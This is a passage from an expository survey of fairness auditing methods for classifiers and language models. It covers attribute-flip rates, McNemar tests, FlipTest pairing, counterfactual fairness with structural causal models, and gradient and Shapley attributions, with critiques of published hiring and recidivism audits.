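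The flip rate therefore understates how much a classifier relies on sex when most people are far from the threshold. It also changes whenever the employer moves the threshold, even if the classifier stays the same. Score differences avoid both problems but include changes that affect nobody's outcome. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, reports both measures separately.

### Two hiring rules

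The parity gap can be zero even when the flip rate is 100%. Suppose an employer hires only men with a degree and women without one. If half of each sex has a degree, the employer hires half of the men and half of the women, so there is no parity gap. But changing any applicant's sex alone would reverse the decision.

Another employer hires everyone with at least five years of experience. Changing an applicant's sex never changes the decision, so the flip rate is zero. If 60% of the men and 30% of the women have enough experience, the parity gap is 30 percentage points.

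The second rule seems to contradict a theorem by Galhotra and colleagues, which states that the parity gap cannot exceed the flip rate. The theorem applies only when the test covers every possible record equally. Each man's record then has an otherwise identical woman's record. Let m be the share of these pairs in which the classifier accepts only the man, and w the share in which it accepts only the woman:

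parity gap = m − w

flip rate = m + w

For the degree rule, m and w are both 0.5. For the experience rule, both are zero because men and women in this artificial population have the same experience. Among real applicants, the features differ by sex, which can create a gap without any flips.

### Do the flips favour one group?

These formulas also show why the direction of flips matters. Ten flips that all favour men suggest a consistent preference, while five in each direction might be accidents of training. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, estimates how likely an imbalance is to arise by chance. As Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, explain, the test ignores pairs with the same outcome. With n₁ changes in one direction and n₂ in the other, the basic version calculates:

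χ² = (n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. For small numbers, Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version, which assumes each change is equally likely to go in either direction. Its p-value is the two-sided probability of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one, minus the probability of exactly the observed count.

In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, Joshi (2025) applied the mid-p test to four models that predict whether people will reoffend, using data on 25,750 Black and white people. The table combines Joshi's results for the two groups. The favourable prediction is that a person will not reoffend, and the parity gap is the white rate minus the Black rate.

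| Model | Parity gap | Flip rate | Favourable only as Black | Favourable only as white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.3 points | 0.3% | 27 | 42 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 4.9 points | 2.4% | 619 | 0 |
| Random forest | 6.4 points | 2.6% | 320 | 361 |
| Gradient boosting | 4.7 points | 2.8% | 585 | 132 |

All four models gave white people more favourable predictions overall. Yet when only race was changed, every prediction that flipped in linear discriminant analysis, and most of those in gradient boosting, favoured being Black. Joshi tested each racial group separately and found the imbalance significant in both models. Joshi concluded that this is "not an indication of bias" and that the models "may be practicing reverse discrimination".

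Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Linear discriminant analysis gave 265 white people an unfavourable prediction that would have been favourable with a different entry in the race column. That is disparate treatment in the ordinary sense, whichever group benefits, though the direction matters for deciding what to do about it. One possible explanation is that police arrest Black people more readily, so the same arrest record is less predictive of a Black person's future behaviour, and the model uses race to correct for this. Treating everyone as white would reduce the flip rate to zero, but 354 Black people would lose their favourable prediction and the parity gap would grow from 4.9 to 7.3 points.

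Changing race flipped more people's predictions in the random forest than in linear discriminant analysis, although the random forest's flips did not significantly favor either direction. That non-significant result means only that neither direction clearly dominates. *Instability Floors* (2026), on audits of medical AI systems, makes the general point that a test of direction can miss opposing effects that cancel out.

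With logistic regression, 27 Black people would have received a favourable prediction only if recorded as white, and 14 only if recorded as Black. Joshi reports a p-value of 0.0516, just short of significance, but the mid-p formula gives 0.044. This is still weak evidence of a consistent disadvantage, because it is one of eight tests and changing race changed the prediction for 41 of 14,801 Black people.

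### Harmful flips in a hiring audit

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, distinguishes harmful flips from other flips. A harmful flip is a rejection that would have been an acceptance if the person had belonged to the advantaged group. Barach trained separate logistic regressions on Adult and COMPAS. The Adult model stands in for hiring software, with a predicted income above $50,000 treated as a decision to advance the applicant. The audit resets people's protected attributes to a common baseline, meant to represent the advantaged group, and checks whether the decision changes. On COMPAS it resets only race. On Adult it resets sex, race and age together, so it doesn't give a flip rate for any single attribute.

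| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| All flips | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Harmful flips | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.078 (sex) | 0.645 (race) |
| Ratio after reversing all flips | 0.449 (sex) | 0.703 (race) |

Adult has three times as many flips as COMPAS but only a third as many harmful ones. One harmed applicant in Adult scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced with the baseline values. In about 7.1% of decisions, the applicant advanced but would have been rejected with the baseline values.

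This second figure is odd because, in a logistic regression, moving someone into the group that the model favours can only raise their score. At least one of the resets must have moved people out of the favoured group. The age reset may have done this, since Barach classes people of forty or over as disadvantaged, following US age discrimination law, but older workers tend to earn more. The 8.0% is therefore a poor estimate of how many applicants discrimination harmed.

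Barach also tried changing every flipped decision to the one the person would have received with the baseline values. Women's selection rate rose from under 8% of men's to 45%. But with 7.1% of applicants losing a favourable decision and 0.9% gaining one, the share who advanced must have fallen from 12.8% to about 6.6%. The figures imply that men's rate dropped from about 18% to 8% while women's rose from 1.4% to 3.6%, so most of the improvement was levelling down. The ratio of women's rate to men's also stayed well below 0.8, which Barach attributes to features such as education and working hours that correlate with the protected attributes.

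Barach reports that the size of the score change identifies flips with an AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.672 for group membership. The higher AUC is less impressive than it sounds, because calculating the score change requires running the classifier on both versions of the record, which already reveals every flip.

### Classifiers that never see the attribute

The main weakness of the attribute-flip test is that a classifier passes automatically if the protected attribute is not one of its inputs, because flipping the attribute then cannot change the output. Kamiran and Calders' decision tree without the sex column would have a flip rate of zero despite its parity gap of 16.65 points.

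*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea of a flip to classifiers that don't use the protected attribute. In its example, a bank's classifier refuses a loan to Anna, a researcher, without using her sex. A program makes small changes to her record, such as a higher income or a longer employment contract, until the classifier accepts it. A second classifier, trained to predict sex from the same features, is then run on the original and changed records. If it predicts that the original belongs to a woman and the changed one to a man, Anna's record had to look more like a man's for her to get the loan.

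The researchers generate 100 accepted versions of each rejected person's record and measure how many appear to belong to the other group. In *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023), the same team reports the results by sex. On the Adult dataset, with XGBoost, a classifier that combines many decision trees, 79.5% of the accepted versions of rejected women looked male, while 9.1% of those for rejected men looked female.

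This detects proxies that flipping the attribute misses, but it does not show that using them is unfair. Under the rule requiring five years of experience, a woman with three years needs two more to qualify. If experienced applicants are mostly men, the second classifier may classify her record as a man's once those years are added, even if the job does need that experience.

The result also depends on both added programs. For adversarial debiasing on Adult, the difference between women's and men's percentages was 8.0 points when one program generated new records, but 53.9 points when it searched the dataset for similar accepted people. The other program, a classifier that predicts sex, was right 69% of the time on German Credit, no better than guessing "male" for everyone.

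*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) compares real people instead of altering their records. It uses optimal transport to pair women with men so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. It then lists the women the classifier rejected while accepting their partners, and the women it accepted while rejecting their partners. If the groups are the same size and each person has one partner, the two lists are equally long exactly when the parity gap is zero.

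When many members of a group do better than their partners and equally many do worse, demographic parity may hide unequal treatment within the group. In a simulated hiring example, the women who did better than their partners had much longer hair than those who did worse. Black and colleagues treat such patterns as a reason to investigate further, since a difference in qualifications between partners could also explain the different decisions.

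This kind of comparison is only as reliable as the matching. Joshi also paired each person in the reoffending data with the most similar person of the other race, and found that all four models favoured white people. For linear discriminant analysis, this is the opposite of the flip result. But that model gave different predictions for about 48% of the pairs, and random pairing would have given about 46%. The paired people were evidently not similar in the ways that affected the model's predictions, so the comparison adds little information beyond the parity gap.

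### Names and pronouns

A CV or letter may have no field for sex or race, so auditors of classifiers and language models that read text usually change names and pronouns instead. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gave language models CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name. It used 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, and added surnames common in each racial group. The paper's group labels refer to the race and sex a name suggests, not to anyone's actual race or sex.

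*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) explains that a name rarely indicates one attribute alone. It can also suggest ancestry, social class or cultural background. A model that prefers Eleanor to Crystal, both women's names, may be reacting to class. An auditor who tests many names from each group can see whether decisions differ more between groups than between names in the same group.

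Swapping pronouns can similarly change more than the person's apparent group, or fail to change it at all. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about maternity leave produces an unusual text, and the model may react to the oddity. If a CV mentions captaining a women's rowing team, changing only the pronouns leaves a strong clue to the applicant's sex.

Language models can give different answers to the same text, so *Instability Floors* compares the flip rate with a noise floor, the rate at which decisions change when the input stays the same. If a model accepts one version with probability p and the other with probability q, the expected flip rate exceeds the average noise floor of the two versions by (p − q)². Suppose a model accepts a CV 50% of the time with a woman's name and 60% of the time with a man's. Its decisions on the two versions will differ in 50% of paired runs, but two runs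 on the same version already differ in 49% on average. People's chances of acceptance can therefore differ substantially even when the flip rate is close to the noise floor. The same correction applies to mitigation methods whose decisions are partly random, such as exponentiated gradient reduction and equalized-odds post-processing.

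## Counterfactual fairness and causal models

The attribute-flip test ignores how sex or race may have shaped the rest of a person's record. A woman with four years of experience might have had six if she had been a man, because employers would have hired her sooner. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in the paper of that name, accounts for those two years by requiring the decision to stay the same when the attribute changes along with everything it causes. Applying this condition requires a theory of what causes what.

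### Structural causal models

A structural causal model writes such a theory down as equations. It has three parts:

- background variables, U, which nothing else in the model causes and which datasets usually do not record
- observed variables, V, such as sex and experience
- a set of equations, F, one for each observed variable, which give its value once its causes are known.

A causal graph of the model has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. Each equation describes a mechanism rather than a correlation, so a researcher can represent an intervention by replacing one equation and leaving the others in place.

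Suppose that A is 1 for men and 0 for women, and that experience in years is E = U + 2A. Here U covers everything except sex that affects a person's experience. As in an earlier example, the employer accepts anyone with at least five years. A man with U = 4 has six years and gets the job, and changing only his sex on the form would not alter that. Finding the causal counterfactual takes three steps:

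1. **Infer the background factors** (abduction). His record shows E = 6 and A = 1, so U = 6 − 2 = 4.
2. **Change the attribute** (action). Set A to 0 and leave U at 4.
3. **Recompute what follows** (prediction). E is now 4 + 0 = 4, which is below five, so the employer rejects him.

The rule is therefore not counterfactually fair. In most models the record does not determine U exactly, and the first step gives a range of possible values with probabilities. Kusner and colleagues therefore define the condition in terms of probabilities:

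P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Ŷ is the decision, X is the person's other features, and A←a′ means the attribute takes the value a′ and its effects follow. Both sides of the equation start from the same real record. The equation has to hold for every record, because a condition on averages would allow a classifier to strongly favour half of a group and penalise the other half equally.

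### Building a counterfactually fair classifier

*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) also describes the safest method, which is to use only variables that the protected attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. Few recorded features qualify when the attribute is sex or race. Kusner and colleagues offer two alternatives that need stronger assumptions. A developer can assume a hidden factor, such as knowledge, and estimate it from the recorded data. Or the developer can assume that each feature is the sum of the attribute's effect and a remainder specific to the person, and use only the remainder.

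In the example, the remainder is U = E − 2A. If the employer accepts everyone with U of at least 4, a man needs six years of experience and a woman needs four. This rule is counterfactually fair but fails the attribute-flip test, because it has to use sex to remove the effect of sex on experience. A woman with four years gets the job, but if her form said "male" and still listed four years, her U would be 2 and the rule would reject her.

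Kusner and colleagues illustrate the same point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone therefore overcharges people of that race. Adding race to a linear model corrects their prices, because it separates the effect of race on colour preference from the effect of aggression. Zhang and colleagues' debiased classifier, which subtracted group 1's average advantage, is also counterfactually fair if being in group 1 raises every individual's measurement by exactly one unit.

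Kusner and colleagues tested their methods on records of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools, predicting first-year grades from college grades and entrance exam (LSAT) scores. The typical prediction error was 0.873 with all features, 0.894 without race and sex, 0.929 with estimated knowledge and 0.918 with remainders. The first two models failed the counterfactual test for race but looked roughly fair for sex, because sex had little effect on grades and scores in the causal model. The researchers used the knowledge model to simulate the counterfactual students, so these test results depend on that model being correct.

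### Which effects count as discrimination

A protected attribute can affect a decision directly, when the classifier uses it, or indirectly, through features such as experience. The attribute-flip test detects only the direct effect. Basic counterfactual fairness covers the total effect, along every path in the causal graph. Path-specific versions cover only the paths that someone has judged unfair.

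Suppose that one of men's two extra years in the example comes from earlier employers' preference for men, and the other from compulsory military service, which only men do and which counts as experience. Someone who objects only to the employers' preference would subtract one year from the man with six. He would then have five and still get the job, whereas subtracting both years would leave him with four and he would not get it. The employer's rule still fails this narrower test for other people, such as a man with U = 3, whose five years would become four.

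Statistics cannot settle which paths are unfair. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) uses the example of hiring for manual labour. If physical strength is an "admissible" feature, an employer may select for it even though sex affects strength, but sex may not influence hiring in any other way. Its data-cleaning method enforces this condition, called justifiable fairness, which requires every path from the protected attribute to the decision to pass through an admissible feature. Basic counterfactual fairness would generally forbid selecting for strength. An employer could defend the five-year rule by calling experience admissible, and critics could reply that women lack experience because of earlier discrimination.

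Under the basic version, even a perfect prediction of who will default on a loan can fail to be counterfactually fair, a result that lenders would resist. This happens if prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of a group and unemployment makes people default, because group membership is then a cause of default. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers the objection that a loan may not help such applicants, since their risk of default is real. Silva, who helped to invent counterfactual fairness, suggests using an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and counterfactually fair scores to rank the rest. Governments or charities could also bear part of the loss when a borrower defaults, but this answers the objection only where somebody is willing to pay.

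### Pairing people instead of modelling causes

FlipTest tests for similar effects without a causal graph by using optimal transport to pair people from different groups. With a single feature, it pairs people by rank, so the most experienced man is paired with the most experienced woman. If U has the same distribution among men and women in the example, FlipTest pairs a man who has six years of experience with a woman who has four, which matches his causal counterfactual because changing sex would not change anyone's rank. With several features, the pairs also depend on how the auditor measures distance between people.

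Black and colleagues found that exact pairs varied greatly from sample to sample, so they trained a neural network to generate a counterpart for each person. This method is more stable but adds errors. When they compared two samples from the same distribution, they found 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, although an exact pairing with enough data would have given none.

Black and colleagues' policing case uses Chicago data on people at risk of involvement in a shooting. Earlier research had found little bias in models trained on these data, so they deliberately built a biased classifier. It used only age and the number of drug arrests, which is weakly correlated with race. It marked 3,683 Black people as high risk, and 1,290 of them had a white counterpart whom it marked as low risk. Only four Black people were marked as low risk when their white counterpart was marked as high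 risk. The 1,290 were younger and had more drug arrests than Black people in the data overall, and drug arrests were the feature that differed most between them and their counterparts. FlipTest detected the planted bias, which is evidence about the method rather than about the Chicago police.

Another comparison shows how pairs can mislead. Among people whose label was high risk, 216 Black people did worse than their white counterparts and 102 did better. Many of the 102 appear to be older Black people whom the method paired with younger white people, because all the white people with that label were quite young. The classifier treated youth as a risk, so these results may reflect the age difference between the two groups.

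In the earlier hiring simulation, a classifier trained to equalise hiring rates chose 27% of 10,000 men and 30% of 10,000 women. FlipTest found 715 rejected women with a hired counterpart and 1,215 hired women with a rejected one. Decisions therefore differed in 19% of pairs despite a parity gap of only three points, partly because the classifier used hair length as a proxy for sex. With an exact one-to-one pairing, the two counts would have differed by about 300, matching the parity gap. They differed by 500, so the generated counterparts were noticeably inaccurate.

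Black and colleagues also compared FlipTest with Kusner and colleagues' knowledge model on the law school data, using a classifier that had race as an input. The causal model produced 811 flips and FlipTest produced 835, all in the same direction. But the Black applicants on FlipTest's list tended to have higher grades and test scores, so the methods agreed more closely on how many people were affected than on which people were.

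A flip does not prove that race or sex caused the different decisions, or that the feature responsible was a bad basis for them. Black and colleagues show this with a simulated classifier that uses only the number of prior arrests. FlipTest found 2,572 flips against the group with more arrests and none in its favour, although the classifier gave people with equal numbers of arrests equal chances. Whether this is discrimination depends on whether arrests are an admissible feature. The flips can still matter legally, because a claim of disparate impact does not require proof that the protected attribute caused the outcome.

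### Does counterfactual fairness amount to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal model adds little. They first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. Background factors such as U are independent of the protected attribute, so they have the same distribution in every group. A classifier whose decisions depend only on those factors must therefore select the same share of each group.

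The second half is that any classifier that satisfies parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial change. The proof treats the classifier's own decision as the background factor. Parity makes this "factor" independent of group membership, and the output of a second classifier that repeats it cannot change when the attribute changes.

The earlier example of an employer who hires only men with a degree and women without one shows what this proof assumes. If half of each sex has a degree, the rule satisfies demographic parity. It is also counterfactually fair under Rosenblatt and Witter's construction, because a man who is hired would also have been hired as a woman. This requires that every man with a degree would have had none as a woman, and that every man without one would have had one. The construction is mathematically valid, but it is not a plausible account of how people come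 to have degrees.

Silva rejects the second half for this reason. Hidden variables in a causal model are claims about the world, and a researcher cannot choose them to make a classifier pass. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge earlier work showing that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model. They say their result concerns the case where the researcher is free to build the model. Given that qualification, calling the two criteria "basically" equivalent is too strong.

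Silva also gives a counterexample that does not depend on an absurd rule. Take a test score X that follows a bell curve in each group, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let the prediction be a person's standing within their own group:

Ŷ = (X − μ_A) / σ_A

The predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so parity holds. Whether they are counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores the same person would have in each group. If ρ is 1, someone two standard deviations above the mean in one group would be just as far above it in the other, and the prediction is fair. If ρ is 0.5, that person would on average be only one standard deviation above the mean in the other group. Nobody has a score in both groups, so no dataset or experiment can reveal ρ. FlipTest's pairing by rank amounts to assuming that ρ is 1.

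Silva shows that the first half of the argument can also fail if the classifier uses a feature that is associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it, and that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to parity.

Where the first half does apply, it provides a check on the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter compared predictions for four race-sex groups in the law school data. Predictions based on estimated knowledge had statistically indistinguishable distributions across the groups (p = 0.951), but predictions based on remainders clearly differed (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). True remainders would not differ between groups, so the equations used to calculate them do not fit these data. Passing the check proves much less than failing it. Kim and Kim (2025), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models on Educational Datasets*, scored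 models by the distance between groups' prediction distributions. In the law school data, this distance fell from 1.034 with all features to 0.129 with a counterfactual method. This shows that the groups' predictions became more alike, but not that each student's prediction would stay the same if their race were different.

### When a group metric can stand in for the causal test

The relation between the two kinds of fairness depends on how the bias entered the data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a different group metric in each of three situations:

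| Source of bias | Example | Equivalent metric |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the label | Race affects whether police record a crime, but not whether a person commits one | Demographic parity |
| Selection that depends on the label | Sick patients and richer patients are likelier to have laboratory tests, and the data cover only tested patients | Equalized odds |
| Selection that depends on the features | The data cover only a bank's own customers, whose finances and group both affected their choice of bank | Calibration |

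These results help in choosing between metrics that usually conflict, but they depend on three assumptions. The protected attribute must share no hidden cause with the other variables. Its association with the true outcome must be spurious, meaning that neither affects the other. Finally, no two causal effects may cancel each other exactly (faithfulness).

Bias mitigation puts the last assumption in doubt. Training for parity can lead a classifier to offset an indirect effect of group membership with an equal and opposite direct effect, as happened with Zhang and colleagues' classifier. Silva describes this offsetting as a violation of faithfulness. A mitigated classifier may therefore have a parity gap of zero because the effects cancel on average, while its individual decisions still depend on group membership.

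### Edited photographs and the role of hair length

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the relation between counterfactual and group fairness on photographs of faces. The classifiers had to recognise blond hair in the CelebA collection and smiles in the LFW collection. An image-editing model changed features such as beards and jawlines to make women look like men and men like women. Counterfactual disparity is the share of photographs whose classification changes after the edit. The equalized-odds gap is the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gives a particular answer for photographs with the same true label.

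Counterfactual pairing is a training method that penalises a classifier for representing a photograph and its edited version differently. On CelebA, it cut counterfactual disparity from 10.26% to 2.53%, but the equalized-odds gap rose from 47.10 to 51.01 points. On LFW, disparity fell from 18.06% to 9.20% and the gap rose from 7.66 to 8.74 points. These increases are small compared with the variation between four training runs; on CelebA, the standard deviation of the gap was 5.57 points before pairing and 1.71 after. Pairing therefore did not reduce the gap in these results, but they are only weak evidence that it made the gap worse.

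Jung and colleagues attribute the failure to features that are correlated with sex but not, in their causal model, caused by it, with hair length as their main example. The edited photographs keep the original hair, so a classifier can classify a woman's photograph and its edited version the same way while still relying on long hair. Because women have long hair more often, its errors still differ by sex. Jung and colleagues prove that, for a counterfactually fair classifier, the equalized-odds gap cannot exceed a measure of how much such a feature can change the classifier's predictions. The gap is therefore zero if the feature has no influence, but may be large if its influence is large.

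To test the explanation, they lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 CelebA photographs. The ordinary classifier's prediction changed in 15.27% of cases, and the prediction of the one trained with pairing changed in 20.37%. Pairing seems to have made the classifier rely less on beards and jawlines and more on hair length. They found a similar result with an artificial dataset in which they controlled the correlation between two kinds of image distortion. As the correlation rose, pairing kept counterfactual disparity low but failed to achieve equalized odds.

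Their remedy, counterfactual knowledge distillation, uses the ordinary classifier as a teacher because it depends less on hair length. The teacher processes both versions of each photograph, and a new classifier learns to match the average of the two resulting internal representations, whichever version it is given. The researchers also add the pairing penalty. On CelebA, the new classifier changed its answer in only 10.85% of the hair tests. The table compares it with other methods, including reweighing and MFD, which penalises differences between the groups' internal representations. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

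| Method | CelebA disparity | CelebA gap | LFW disparity | LFW gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 10.26 | 47.10 | 18.06 | 7.66 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 2.53 | 51.01 | 9.20 | 8.74 |
| Reweighing | 5.50 | 24.21 | 18.68 | 6.92 |
| MFD | 4.61 | 19.00 | 16.07 | 2.15 |
| MFD with edited photographs | 3.87 | 14.36 | 19.36 | 2.47 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 4.44 | 13.23 | 7.94 | 1.88 |

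The remedy greatly reduced both kinds of unfairness but lowered accuracy by 2.45 points on CelebA and 1.59 on LFW. Its advantage over other methods is clearest on LFW, where MFD left many more predictions dependent on the edit. On CelebA, MFD with edited photographs did about as well as the remedy. Jung and colleagues conclude that methods aimed at group fairness have little effect on counterfactual disparity. The LFW results fit that conclusion, but reweighing nearly halved the disparity on CelebA.

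The disparity figures come from test sets of only 230 photographs for CelebA and 144 for LFW. The fall from 10.26% to 2.53% is a change from about 24 photographs to about six, too large to be chance. The difference between pairing and the remedy on CelebA is only about four photographs. The researchers began with 720 and 632 edited pairs and discarded those that fewer than three of five annotators judged correct. More edits of men failed, so about two thirds of the remaining CelebA photographs originally showed women. In a second check, other annotators agreed that the edits had changed the apparent sex in at least 96% of cases.

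The conclusion also depends on the claim that sex does not cause hair length. If social convention leads women to grow their hair, a full causal counterfactual would change the hair too, and the edited photographs are closer to an attribute-flip test. Even if the claim is right, the experiment does not contradict Anthis and Veitch, because the link between hair length and sex violates their assumption that the protected attribute shares no hidden cause with other features.

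### Can anyone verify the causal model?

The disagreement about hair length illustrates a general problem. Data can rule out some causal models, but many others will fit equally well. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. In the hiring example, sex might add exactly two years to everyone's experience, or it might add two on average but much more for some people than for others. Silva shows that models that differ in this way can produce the same data and experimental results but give different answers about whether a classifier is fair to a particular person.

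Kusner and colleagues reply that the alternative is to make such assumptions without stating them. Anyone who infers from equal averages that no individual suffered discrimination is also making a claim about counterfactuals. Kusner's group recommends treating a causal model as provisional and, when several models are plausible, training a classifier that is approximately fair under all of them. Silva favours calculating the range of answers that the data allow instead of a single answer. Both proposals reduce dependence on a single causal graph, but the range may be too wide to decide a particular case.

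Other researchers try to avoid specifying the graph. Kim and Kim used an algorithm that assumes linear effects to estimate graphs from student records, then dropped the weakest links. Zheng and colleagues estimated what the data would look like if the protected attribute acted only through admissible features. Their method does not need a complete graph, but it assumes faithfulness and requires someone to list the admissible features.

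### The same person of another race

Even with a correct list of causes, "the same person of another race" might not have a clear meaning. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court has judged likely to reoffend. A white Bob might be someone with white parents, or someone whose parents had white parents. He might have grown up in the same mostly Black neighbourhood or in a mostly white one. Each version has a different record and might get a different risk score. Rosenblatt and Witter cite a more radical conclusion from *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), that counterfactual fairness may depend on an incoherent theory of social categories.

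Kusner and colleagues answer that "changing race" is shorthand for many specific changes. Each might be possible alone, even if nobody could make them all at once. Experiments that change the name on a job application make one of these changes by altering the race that an employer perceives. Silva is more dismissive of the objection that race cannot be a cause because no single intervention controls every aspect of it, calling this a "zombie" argument.

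These replies defend the idea that race can have effects, but they do not specify which version of Bob an auditor should use. The auditor has to state which aspect of race changes and when in Bob's life it changes. If only the court's perception of his race changes, his address and arrest record stay the same. If the change comes at birth, the auditor also needs equations for how race affected where he lived, how he found work and how often the police arrested him.

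## Gradient-based tests

A gradient describes how a classifier's score responds to small changes in its inputs. Gradient-based tests, like the attribute-flip test, require no theory of what race or sex causes. Researchers use gradients to measure how sensitive the score is to the protected attribute and to search for records, often of invented people, whose decision flips when only that attribute changes.

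### The slope and the jump

Neural networks and logistic regressions treat a protected attribute as a number. Let a be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let f(x, a) be the score of a person with other features x. The sensitivity is the derivative ∂f/∂a, the slope of the score with respect to a when x is fixed. An attribute flip moves a from 0 to 1, so it changes the score by f(x, 1) − f(x, 0). The slope equals this change if the score is linear in a, but most classifiers' scores are not.

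A logistic regression converts its weighted sum of features, the logit z, into a score with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). If the coefficient of sex is 0.8, the derivative is:

∂f/∂a = 0.8 × f × (1 − f)

A man with a logit of 0 has a score of 50% and a derivative of 0.2. As a woman he would have a logit of −0.8 and a score of 31%, so the derivative is close to the actual change of 19 points. With a threshold of 50%, he would lose the job as a woman. A man with a logit of 4 has a score of 98.2% and a derivative of only about 0.014. As a woman he would score 96.1% and still get the job. The coefficient is the same for both men, but the curve is nearly flat at high scores. Only men who score at least 50% and less than 69% would be rejected as women, and their number can't be determined from the coefficient or the derivative.

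The slope can also miss a large jump. Suppose that a neural network has learned a steep gate:

f = σ(20(a − 0.5))

The score is almost 0 for every woman (a = 0) and almost 1 for every man (a = 1), so sex alone decides the outcome. Yet the derivative of the score with respect to a is only about 0.0009 at both values, so a gradient-based test would miss the effect. The curve climbs only around a = 0.5, where its slope is 5. Nobody in the data has a value of 0.5, so the training records barely constrain the curve there. For an attribute with two values, the difference between the two scores is as easy to calculate as the derivative and avoids this error. The derivative makes more sense for an attribute like age, where people differ by small amounts.

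### Averages over people

To describe a whole classifier, an auditor can average the derivative over many people. This doesn't help with the gate, because everyone in the data is at one of its flat ends. Positive and negative derivatives can also cancel out. Consider a smooth version of the earlier example, in which an employer hires only men with a degree and women without one. The derivative is positive for people with a degree and negative for everyone else. If half of the applicants have a degree, the average is zero even though changing any applicant's sex would flip the decision. Averaging the absolute values avoids the cancellation but doesn't show which sex benefits.

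The average also depends on how extreme the scores are. Doubling every weight and the constant term in the logistic regression changes no decisions at a 50% threshold, but it raises the derivative for the man with a score of 50% from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowers the other man's from 0.014 to about 0.0005. An auditor who compared average derivatives before and after mitigation could mistake a change in the classifier's confidence for a change in its use of sex.

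### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Attribution methods divide a score among the features that produced it. Integrated gradients start from a baseline record x′, move in a straight line to the person's record x and add up the slopes along the way. Feature i gets the amount:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

If the two records differ only in sex, the attribution to sex equals the jump in the score, which is nearly 1 for the gate. If they also differ in other features, the attribution depends on the choice of baseline. For example, a score could be a × d, where a is 1 for men and 0 for women, and d is 1 for people with a degree and 0 for everyone else. If the baseline is a woman without a degree, the method assigns a man with a degree 0.5 for sex and 0.5 for the degree, although changing only his sex would reduce his score from 1 to 0. It assigns a woman with a degree nothing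 for sex, because her sex matches the baseline's, although changing it would raise her score from 0 to 1. A classifier can therefore use an attribute even when the attribution to it is low.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, are computed by adding the features one at a time and measuring how much each addition changes the score. A feature's attribution is the average change it makes over all possible orders. In the example, sex changes the man's score by 1 if it comes after the degree and by 0 if it comes first, so it again gets 0.5. SHAP, the most common version, usually compares a person with the average of a background group instead of a single baseline record. Exact values take too long to compute when there are many features, so programs approximate them.

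The Shapley value of sex depends on the composition of the background group. For the logit of a logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.8 on sex, the value is 0.8 × (a − share of men), where a is 1 for men and 0 for women. If half of the group are men, the value is +0.4 for men and −0.4 for women. If 90% are men, it is +0.08 for men and −0.72 for women, and its average size over the group is 0.144. The same classifier then seems to rely on sex about a third as much, because there are fewer women in the data.

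### How attributions treat proxies

Suppose that a classifier's score is simply years of experience, and that half of the applicants are men. Men have six years on average and women have four. The derivative with respect to sex is zero, and so is the integrated gradient. For a man with six years, who is one year above the overall average, Shapley values can divide that year in two ways:

- If the program fills in unknown features with values from the whole population, experience gets the full year and sex gets nothing.
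- If the program fills them in with values typical of similar people, knowing that he is a man raises his expected experience from five years to six. Sex then gets half a year, and experience gets the other half.

The first version describes the classifier correctly but doesn't show that experience is a proxy for sex. The second shows this connection but can mislead readers into thinking the classifier uses sex directly. An auditor therefore needs to know which version a program calculates.

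Proxies can also make it hard to tell whether a classifier uses an attribute directly. If one column exactly duplicates the sex column, a logistic regression can put a coefficient of 0.8 on either column and zero on the other. Its decisions about real applicants are the same either way, but its derivative with respect to the sex column is zero when the coefficient of 0.8 is on the duplicate.

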